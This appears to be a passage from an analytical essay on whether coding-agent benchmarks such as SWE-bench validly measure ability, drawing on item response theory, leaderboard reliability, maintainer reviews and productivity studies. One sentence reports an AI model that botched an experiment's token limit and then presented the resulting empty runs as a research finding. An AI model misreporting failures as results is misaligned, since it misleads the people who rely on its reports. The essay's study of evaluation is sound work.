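Suppose that 200 tasks come from one repository and that their results have a correlation of just 0.02 after accounting for ability. The term in brackets is then 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98, so the estimate is only as precise as one from about 40 independent tasks. Error bars from an item response model that assumes independence would be less than half as wide as they should be.

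In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for such links between questions in the results of more than 4,000 language models on six benchmarks, none of which involved coding agents. Some pairs of questions remained linked under all six statistical structures they tried, including one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. The SWE-bench maintainers publish per-task results for most submissions, so researchers could run a similar check on coding agents.

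### The same task parameters for every system

The formula gives each task the same difficulty for every system. This is part of measurement invariance, the requirement that systems with the same ability have the same chance of passing a task, whatever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers must check for invariance before they interpret an AI model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait. The requirement also applies to comparisons between agents.

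Prior exposure breaks it. Take a system with θ = 0 and a task with a = 2 and b = 1. The system passes 12% of the time:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2 × (0 − 1))) = 0.12

If the system saw the fix in training, the task may be much easier for it. Suppose that exposure shifts b from 1 to −1 for this system only:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2 × (0 + 1))) = 0.88

Now suppose that a whole benchmark consists of such tasks, and that researchers have estimated their difficulty from systems that never saw the fixes. The ability they would infer for the exposed system depends on how many fixes it saw:

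| Share of fixes seen | Pass rate | Inferred ability | True ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| All | 88% | 2 | 0 |

In the middle row, someone who knows which fixes leaked can detect the problem. The item response model predicts a 50% pass rate on every task, but the system passes 88% of the tasks it has seen and 12% of the others. Psychometricians call it differential item functioning when systems of equal ability in different groups have different chances of passing the same task.

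There is nothing to detect in the last row because the formula contains only the difference θ − b, so lowering every difficulty by 2 has the same effect as raising the system's ability by 2. An item response model can therefore fit the results perfectly even when its ability estimate reflects memory rather than skill. Separating the two requires tasks that the system has certainly not seen.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a related problem with translated benchmarks. The standard test for differential item functioning first matches groups on ability, but language affects models' overall performance, so there is no clean measure of ability to match them on. Exposure to a whole benchmark causes the same problem because it also affects models' overall scores.

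Real agents probably violate invariance to some degree. When Chen and colleagues disguised familiar code, some models lost more points than others, so the original tasks seem to have been easier for some models than for others of equal skill. The interactions between models and scaffolds on the SWE-bench leaderboard are also evidence of this.

However, tasks that people judge harder also tend to be harder for agents. Liu and colleagues compared the results of the ten leading submissions on Verified with time estimates that human reviewers had made before any of those agents existed. Of the 285 tasks that all ten solved, the reviewers had rated 49% at under 15 minutes and none at over four hours. Of the 51 tasks that none of the ten solved, they had rated 14% at under 15 minutes and 33% at over an hour. Some of the unsolved tasks rated at under 15 minutes may have faulty tests.

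### Stability across occasions

Psychologists expect a trait such as intelligence to change little from one week to the next. An agent with a fixed model, scaffold and settings should be more stable than a person, since it does not get tired or remember the last test. But developers keep changing agents without renaming them. The three submissions of epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, differed by up to 116 tasks, more than twice the spread of the top thirty submissions.

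New tools or a longer context can also change which tasks are easy. A web browser might help an agent with unfamiliar libraries but not with plain logic errors. A single increase in θ would describe that change poorly, because the formula would predict gains on both. An ability estimate for an agent needs a date and a full description of the set-up, and it may not apply after an update.

Rerunning agents also helps with an old question about what the probability P means. Borsboom and colleagues explain that if John has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, this could mean that he would succeed in 70% of repeated attempts, or that 70% of people at his level always succeed and the rest always fail. Psychologists cannot check directly which is true, because they would have to erase John's memory between attempts.

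Evaluators can run an agent on the same task several times. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified in a typical run. If its chance of passing had been 34.4% on every task, it would have passed 88% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% every time. If each task had a fixed outcome, both figures would have been 34.4%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, so the agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed on about 37% of the tasks. For this agent, P reflects both chance in the agent's behavior and fixed differences between tasks.

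### A meaningful population of test-takers

Ability on a latent trait is relative to the others who took the test. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, imagines that John scores 1 on an intelligence scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This means only that 84% of the population is below him. John's score would drop to 0 if he became less intelligent, but also if he stayed the same and the average rose by one standard deviation.

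Census data can define the population for an IQ test, but coding agents have no obvious population. Liu and colleagues analysed 134 submissions that teams chose to enter to Verified between 2023 and 2025. The submissions solved between 2 and 396 of the 500 tasks. Leaving out the weak early entries would raise the average and narrow the spread, which would shift the standardised abilities of the remaining agents even though the agents had not changed.

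The entries are not independent either. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues warn that many submissions to the leaderboard they studied are modified copies of a few base models, which makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases them towards the most common model families. SWE-bench has a similar problem because many teams build scaffolds around the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds, so a task that suits that model will look easier than it would in a more varied group.

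### Assumptions that also fail for people

People violate several of these assumptions too. Students find a question easier if they have seen it before, and their answers to questions about the same reading passage are correlated for reasons besides the trait. A deeper problem, according to Borsboom and colleagues, is that psychologists usually fit these models to differences between people and then use them to explain what happens inside one person.

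In one thought experiment, Einstein completes the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He looks at the numbers, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This process involves perception, memory and insight, but general intelligence is not one of the steps. It describes how Einstein differs from other people. Two people with equal scores may also fail the same question for different reasons, one because he forgets the pattern and the other because he cannot picture a rotated shape.

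Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations in which each person's behaviour over time had a different structure, with one trait for some people and several for others. A model with one or two traits still fitted the differences between these people extremely well. In another example, a researcher treated people's coin tosses as answers to test questions, and the Rasch model fitted perfectly, although nobody has a trait for getting heads. A good fit across agents therefore does not show that the same skill produces each agent's scores.

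Height is a more convincing example. Einstein could reach a higher shelf if he wore platform shoes, and so could a taller person in his place. Making one person taller has the same effect as replacing him with someone taller, so height is the same dimension within people as between them.

An evaluator could raise an agent's reasoning budget, a cleaner manipulation than psychologists can usually make of a person's intelligence, and see which additional tasks it passes. If they are the tasks that usually separate slightly stronger agents from it, extra reasoning works like extra ability. If they are different tasks, one θ cannot represent both the effect of the budget and the differences between agents.

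### Evidence for a common dimension

Despite these problems, a single ability score for each coding agent predicts a good deal about its results. Liu and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to the 134 submissions and the 468 tasks on which results differed. The model correctly predicted 86.8% of passes and failures, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

The 86.8% is somewhat inflated because it measures accuracy on the same outcomes used to fit the model. But the model has about 1,070 parameters (one for each submission and two for each task) for 62,712 outcomes, so it cannot simply have memorised them. The low base rate is a bigger reason the result looks better than it is. Much of the improvement comes from accounting for differences in task difficulty and overall agent performance, which would exist even if agents had several distinct skills.

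Liu and colleagues also examined whether agents solve the same tasks. For a stronger agent A and a weaker agent B, they calculated:

nesting = (tasks both solve) ÷ (tasks B solves)

Nesting is the share of submission B's solved tasks that submission A also solved, so a value of 1 means that A solved everything B did. If A's successes were spread at random over the benchmark, the expected nesting would be A's pass rate. The two leading submissions each solved 396 of the 500 tasks and had 378 in common, so their nesting is 378 ÷ 396 = 0.95, compared with an expected 396 ÷ 500 = 0.79. Among the 16 submissions that solved at least 370 tasks, the median nesting was 0.935, compared with an expected 0.774.

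The top agents therefore have few strengths that their rivals lack. The two leaders solved 414 tasks between them, only 18 more than either solved alone, and the top ten solved 449 between them. The weakest group in the analysis, with 100 to 199 tasks solved, had a median nesting of 0.712. This is also well above the 0.370 expected by chance, but it leaves more room for individual strengths.

A one-dimensional model predicts a common order of difficulty, but other things could also produce one. Agents built on the same base model will tend to solve the same tasks, and nearly every agent will fail tasks whose tests reject most correct solutions. Exposure to the same public repositories would help many agents with the same fixes. The nesting shows that the agents' results vary mostly along one dimension, but it does not establish that this dimension is software engineering ability.

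### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most ambitious use of a single dimension covers AI models in general. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula has the same shape as the two-parameter model:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

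C is the AI model's capability, D is the difficulty of a whole benchmark, and α describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). The scale therefore does not depend on the average of the models included.

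The scale predicts individual benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It also tracks METR's time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. For models left out of the fit, capability on the scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%, and SWE-bench Verified scores predicted it worse than guessing the average would have. The single-benchmark comparisons often involve few models, so the result for Verified is only weak evidence against that benchmark.

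The strong general pattern may come partly from the range of models. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models have generally had more computation and better training methods than older ones, which improves many skills at once. In *AI Cartography*, the general factor rose reliably with model size. A dimension shared by models from several years of progress may therefore not be the main way that models from the same month differ.

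Ho and colleagues write that a single number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images, several Claude models fell below their predicted scores and Gemini models exceeded theirs. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found a second dimension in similar data and named it "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics.

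The index therefore provides reasonable support for a general scale, but it is a poor tool for choosing a coding agent, because part of the coding strength a buyer cares about is in the residual, the difference between a model's actual score and the score its general capability predicts. The index also uses average benchmark scores instead of results on individual tasks, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double that benchmark's influence.

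### Separate abilities for model and scaffold

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, adapt item response models to coding agents specifically. They replace the agent's single ability with a sum:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θₘ + θₛ − b)))

Here θₘ is the language model's ability, θₛ is the scaffold's contribution, and b is again the task's difficulty. Every task has the same discrimination. Leaderboards rarely have complete agents in common, but they often have models or scaffolds in common, so adding θₘ and θₛ lets researchers link several benchmarks.

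Ge and colleagues tested the formula by predicting results for combinations of model and scaffold that they had left out of the fit. Each model and scaffold had appeared in the fit in some other combination. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The formula scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified. Predicting from each task's average pass rate alone scored 0.852, and an item response model fitted to all the data, including the results it had to predict, scored 0.949.

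This seems to conflict with the evidence that some scaffolds help one model much more than another, since the formula has no term for such interactions. The way accuracy is measured explains much of the discrepancy. The formula scores well if it ranks tasks correctly by difficulty and separates strong agents from weak ones, and an interaction that changes the outcome of a few dozen tasks barely affects that score.

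Ge and colleagues compared different formulas for combining a model's ability with its scaffold's, testing each on randomly withheld results. Adding the two abilities scored 0.939, while using only the larger or only the smaller scored 0.937. The scores are nearly identical, even though the formulas describe very different relationships between a model and its scaffold. The additive formula is good enough for predicting which tasks an agent will pass, but its success is not evidence that models and scaffolds contribute independently. Ge and colleagues also caution that the independence may break down as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

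Their results still give some support to a common dimension. They gave each model one ability across SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and a benchmark for making code faster. A fit to all the data scored 0.913 on Pro, compared with 0.918 for a fit to Pro alone. The two figures may not cover exactly the same agents, but using one scale for all four benchmarks seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly.

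The method can also save money, because a full run on Verified costs several hundred dollars. Ge and colleagues started from the predicted ability of a new combination, then chose the tasks that would reveal most about it. Before the agent had attempted any tasks, the prediction was about as accurate as an estimate from ten randomly chosen tasks. The advantage had disappeared by 40 tasks. Choosing a few tasks this way relies heavily on each task being equally hard for every agent, so memorised fixes could distort the estimate more than in a full run.

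### Why the scale fails at the top

A common dimension may exist across all agents and still be useless for ranking the best ones. Liu and colleagues measured internal consistency with KR-20, a formula that G. Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson published in 1937:

KR-20 = [k ÷ (k − 1)] × [1 − Σp(1 − p) ÷ Var(X)]

Here k is the number of tasks, p is the share of systems that pass a given task, Σ is the sum over all tasks, and Var(X) is the variance of the systems' total scores. If passing one task is unrelated to passing another, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the task variances, and KR-20 is 0. If some systems consistently pass more tasks than others, the totals spread out and KR-20 approaches 1.

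| Submissions to Verified | Tasks with both passes and failures | KR-20 |
|---|---|---|
| All 134 | 94% | 0.994 |
| Top 50 | 64% | 0.940 |
| Top 20 | 42% | 0.722 |
| Top 10 | 33% | 0.475 |

A common rule of thumb is that reliability should be at least 0.90 when a decision concerns an individual. The full leaderboard easily meets that standard, but the top ten falls far short on the same tasks because the leading agents are so similar that the differences between their totals are largely noise.

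In the two-parameter model, a task's contribution to the precision of an ability estimate, called its information, is a²P(1 − P). With a = 2, a task contributes 1.0 if the agent has a 50% chance of passing it, but only 0.19 if that chance is 95%. Verified is most informative about agents slightly below the middle of the leaderboard, and it provides 2.3 times as much information about a median agent as about one in the top ten.

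A task with high discrimination can still fail to separate the best agents. Tasks on which the top ten agents all had the same result had a higher average discrimination (2.52) than tasks on which their results differed (1.82). The first group separates 2023 agents from 2025 agents very well, but it does not help anyone choose between two agents from 2025.

Liu and colleagues also compared neighbours on the leaderboard with McNemar's test, which ignores tasks where two agents had the same result and asks whether the rest favour one of them by more than chance would. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty differed significantly. The typical pair disagreed on 61 tasks and was one task apart in total. With 61 disagreements, one agent would need a lead of roughly:

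1.96 × √61 ≈ 15 tasks

That is about 3 percentage points. Confirming a typical lead among the ten leading pairs, excluding exact ties, would take about 26,000 tasks like the current ones. Dropping the tasks that every agent solves would not help, because they already have no effect on the test result.

A non-significant difference does not prove that two agents are equally good. Agents further apart do differ. Of the 435 possible pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly, although only 41 did after correcting for multiple comparisons. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. The method can therefore rank agents when they differ enough and the benchmark is large enough.

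*AI Cartography* shows a similar pattern for language models without scaffolds. When Hardy, Reuel and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the ordinary average, about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### A score without a trait

An evaluator can interpret a pass rate without assuming any latent trait. The score then estimates how often one fully specified system would succeed on a defined set of tasks:

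expected pass rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) ÷ N

N is the number of tasks in the set, and each p is the system's chance of passing one of them. A full specification includes the versions of the model and scaffold, the tools, the budget and the machine. This definition resembles the formative view, because the tasks define the quantity and success on them doesn't need a common cause.

Suppose a company has 2,000 closed bug reports in its own code. It draws 200 at random, restores the code to its earlier state, and has an agent attempt each one. The agent passes 130, or 65%, which gives a 95% sampling interval of roughly 59% to 71% for the whole set. Because the sample is random, this interval holds even if the bugs involve different skills, vary in difficulty from agent to agent, or are linked because they occur in the same part of the code.

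SWE-bench Verified fits this interpretation only partly. If the defined set is the 500 tasks themselves, there is no sampling error and repeated runs can make the estimate as precise as needed, but few people need those bugs fixed. If the set is all small bugs in popular Python projects, the tasks are not a random sample of it, so the usual margin of error leaves out the bias from how researchers selected them.

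Faulty tests and leaked fixes remain a problem. If the hidden tests reject good patches, the company in the example will underestimate how often the agent fixes bugs. If the agent has seen the public fixes for the closed reports, 65% may be accurate for those reports but too high for next month's.

Dropping the assumption of a latent trait also rules out some useful predictions. The Epoch index can estimate how a model would score on a benchmark it has never attempted, and Ge and colleagues can do the same for a new pairing of model and scaffold. An expected pass rate on 2,000 bugs supports neither estimate. But the company can choose an agent to fix those bugs without knowing whether agents have a general engineering ability. It needs to test both candidates on the same sample and repeat the test when either one changes.

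## Whether scores predict what happens outside the benchmark

A company that tries an agent on 200 of its own closed bugs learns how often the agent's patches pass its tests. The company probably cares more about whether its engineers can use those patches, which is a question about the external aspect of construct validity in Messick's framework.

People base three kinds of prediction on a score. They may expect an agent that scores 60% to resolve about 60% of real issues. They may expect the ranking of agents to hold in real work. Or they may expect rising scores to mean that agents are becoming more useful. A score can support one of these predictions without supporting the others, so each needs its own evidence.

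### What maintainers would merge

The most direct evidence on levels comes from a study METR published in March 2026. METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for the benchmark's tasks. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. A maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

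METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. This blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might remember a fix that the project had merged or recognise habits typical of AI-written code. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

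Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 belonged to METR's separate check for wrongly rejected patches. In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject.

Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged in the past. They accepted 68%. METR used this as a baseline and divided each model's merge rate by it. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, for example:

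adjusted merge rate = 34 ÷ 68 = 50%

The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply that the tests accepted about 58% of the models' attempts, while the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. The baseline includes only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. Even a 16-point gap is large, so a Verified score is not a good estimate of the share of issues for which an agent would produce a mergeable patch on its first try.

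METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. Each agent submitted one patch and received no feedback, while human contributors usually revise theirs after review. METR expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. Feedback from another AI model may not be enough, at least for passing tests. *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) reports an experiment in which one model reviewed another's patch, and the model that wrote the patch could then revise it. The pass or fail result did not change in any of the 40 completed runs. The experiment used only 12 issues, and for nine of them the agent saw just the issue's title, so it is weak evidence of what a maintainer's comments could achieve.

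METR's evidence on change over time is much weaker. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), a difference that is not significant at the usual threshold. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). More recent models might give different results.

The study provides some evidence on rankings too. METR estimated each model's time horizon, here the length of task at which it would succeed half the time:

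| Model | Success judged by hidden tests | Success judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first either way, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie for last. These estimates are rough because Verified has few long tasks, and METR uses the estimates only to measure the overall gap between test results and maintainers' judgments. Still, METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models', which would explain its fall.

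### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

The reasons for rejection point to different flaws in the benchmark. Some patches worked but were rejected because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Hidden tests don't check for this, so an agent can score highly while writing poor-quality code. This is construct underrepresentation if the construct includes writing code that a project can maintain, but not if it is only repairing the reported behaviour.

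Other patches failed to resolve the issue or broke code elsewhere in the project. These patches are failures under either definition, so their passing results are examples of construct-irrelevant easiness. Better tests would catch such patches but would do little about verbose code.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem, so part of its higher score came from weak tests. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the test score barely measures.

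### Merged code when developers change models

The maintainers in METR's study made hypothetical decisions about old issues. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used a policy change to study current work. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. The developers and their projects stayed the same, so a change in their results could show the effect of the model.

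Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, and subtracted the second group's change from the first's to remove influences that affected everyone. With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

Five ordinary model upgrades gave a similar result. Among developers who switched to the new model, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). In an analysis of six upgrades, switchers merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than developers who did not switch, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%.

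This tests whether a difference between two models' scores predicts a difference in real work. Hua concludes that benchmark gains did not really translate into more finished work, but the data support a narrower conclusion because the merge rate had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, the people who later used it were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only about 7 percentage points.

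Merges also involved little independent judgement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A merged pull request counts the same whether the developer spent an hour correcting the agent's code or accepted it immediately, so the merge rate would not show it if Fable 5 saved its users an hour of corrections.

The automatic checks on each pull request are a somewhat better criterion, since they don't depend on the author's standards. After the upgrades, the share of pull requests with a failed check changed by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0). This is evidence against a large improvement in how often code passes projects' own checks. But developers may have fixed many errors before opening the pull request, or given the new model harder tasks.

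Merge decisions also depend on the project. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, analysed agents' pull requests to popular public repositories. After accounting for the agent, the pull request and observable features of the repository, Russo found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long the pull requests took to resolve lay between repositories. Repositories also differed more in how they treated agents' pull requests than in how they treated people's. Similarly, in METR's data, the gap between test scores and adjusted merge rates was 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 43.1 for pytest.

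An agent can have a high merge rate because developers use it in projects with lenient review. Hua partly controlled for this by comparing pull requests from the same developer in the same repository, and found that the merge rate fell by 1.2 points after upgrades. Studies that pool merge rates across repositories are much less informative about which agent is better.

### Developers with and without AI

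People also expect high scores to predict time saved. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers bring tasks from their own open-source projects, and randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. But the developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, according to a summary that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

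The best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, but experts in METR's trial were slower when they used AI on familiar code. Their speed depended on more than whether the model could fix bugs. They had to describe the task, wait, read the result and correct it, and might have finished sooner alone. The slowdown is evidence against inferring productivity from the level of a score. The trial provides no evidence about rankings, because METR did not compare models.

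METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that took 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the largest time savings. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report their time.

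A reanalysis supports the suspicion about missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across the sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers were more likely to withhold these tasks, the overall estimate is too low.

The two trials together suggest that AI tools became more helpful while benchmark scores were rising. They can't show how much of the improvement came from the models, since the tools and the developers' experience with them also changed.

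### Epoch's test of real work

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested current models on work its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of Epoch's tests, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

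Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the two leaders in that round, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, caution that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the criteria they met may have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing, an error that would force a research manager to reject the report even if the code ran perfectly.

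Epoch's results show that a model that leads on benchmarks cannot necessarily do a job unsupervised. They cover too few tasks to reliably rank models with similar scores, although the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, struggled even on the well-defined tasks.

Most of the work was not software engineering, so the failures are only indirect evidence about coding benchmarks. The leading models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that required judgement. This is consistent with coding benchmarks measuring implementation reasonably well but leaving out the decisions around it.

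### The case that rising scores reflect real progress

Even so, the rise in scores from 2% to 80% since 2023 reflects real improvement. Defects in the tests would have to be extraordinary to account for most of the rise. An agent that passes hundreds of varied tasks must be able to find relevant code and change it correctly much of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet both on tests and in the judgment of METR's maintainers. By the maintainers' standards, the time horizon rose from 2 minutes to 8 minutes.

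Developers' behavior is more convincing evidence than their statements about productivity. METR offered to pay developers to work on tasks they chose themselves, about half of them without AI, and a growing share refused. Epoch dropped a chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

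Merged code also provides some evidence of change over time. Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Three language models estimated how long each merged pull request would take an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch added up the estimates for each contributor's working day. The total exceeded 24 hours on 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on 8% a year later.

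Epoch treats those hours as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. The estimates also depend on the judge, and for the typical pull request the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. But the same judges rated work from both years, so a constant tendency to overestimate would not by itself produce a rising trend.

Survey responses show a similar trend. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The first trial is a good reason to distrust the size of these estimates. METR's own staff, who knew its result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

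Outside coding, the Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects, with human evaluators comparing the results to a professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (excerpted by Human Progress) reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out and that the rate has risen rapidly since. Some of that rise may come from stronger scaffolds, which the evaluators introduced along with newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reach a similar conclusion from METR's evaluations and add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

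Each of these sources has serious weaknesses, but they are different ones. Leaked fixes can raise a SWE-bench score but can't explain why a developer would refuse paid work that has to be done without AI, and a maintainer's rating of an anonymous patch isn't inflated by the overconfidence that can affect survey answers. The simplest explanation for all the results is that coding agents have become much more capable.

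The agreement is less useful for judging how much of any particular gain is real. Many things about AI have increased since 2023, and any two of them will correlate over time. A benchmark that overstated progress by half would still rise along with real usefulness. Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar distinction for three benchmarks of non-coding work in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany practical value, but say that high scores would not imply full automation of a profession.

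### Whether coding benchmarks agree with one another

Scores on coding benchmarks should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of other abilities if they are to provide the convergent and discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske wanted.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and about 80% on Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and 69.2%. Both models score much lower on Pro, but Fable 5 leads on both benchmarks. Ge and colleagues successfully fitted one ability scale to four benchmarks, which is broader evidence of convergence.

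Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* provides discriminant evidence by comparing versions of the Epoch index for different subjects. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. If coding benchmarks measured only general capability, the model that leads on the general index should usually lead on them too.

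Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar profile on different tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it came first overall on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but did badly in software engineering. This makes it less likely that the gap on Epoch's index was peculiar to a few benchmarks.

These differences are small compared with the general dimension that Ho and colleagues found across benchmarks, so the separate coding factor seems real but modest. It matters most when someone compares models of similar general capability.

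Coding benchmarks can also agree because they share a method, and Verified and Pro use nearly the same one. A model trained heavily on tasks like theirs would do well on both and still look better at coding than at mathematics. The convergent and discriminant evidence would be the same whether the training had taught general engineering or only how to pass this kind of test.

METR's study is useful because it measures the same ability with a different method, which can separate the two explanations. Maintainer review and hidden tests of the same patches gave the same best model but different results for GPT-5. Extending that design to 20 or 30 agents and a second skill, such as code review, would fill in the kind of matrix Campbell and Fiske proposed. Berndt and colleagues note that evidence on factor structure would also help.

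### Choosing an agent

When people act on scores, Messick's consequential aspect separates harm that comes from underrepresentation or irrelevant variance from results that are merely unwelcome.

Suppose a team buys the agent with the highest pass rate, and the team's reviewers then spend hours tidying its code. The benchmark didn't measure code quality, so this harm comes from construct underrepresentation and counts against using the score to choose an agent. If the agent scored highest because it had memorised public fixes, the harm comes from construct-irrelevant variance and also counts against that use.

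Now suppose the team pays more for a stronger agent and merges no more code, because the cheaper agent could already handle its simple tasks. The score may have measured the difference in ability accurately, but the team was wrong to assume it needed the extra ability. Hua's results could reflect either situation, so they don't by themselves show a flaw in SWE-bench Pro.

Scores also influence what laboratories work on, and OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities. If a laboratory trains for pass rates while maintainers reject working patches for their style, it may put too little effort into code quality. This neglect would count against validity because it results from what the tests leave out.

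### Safety decisions

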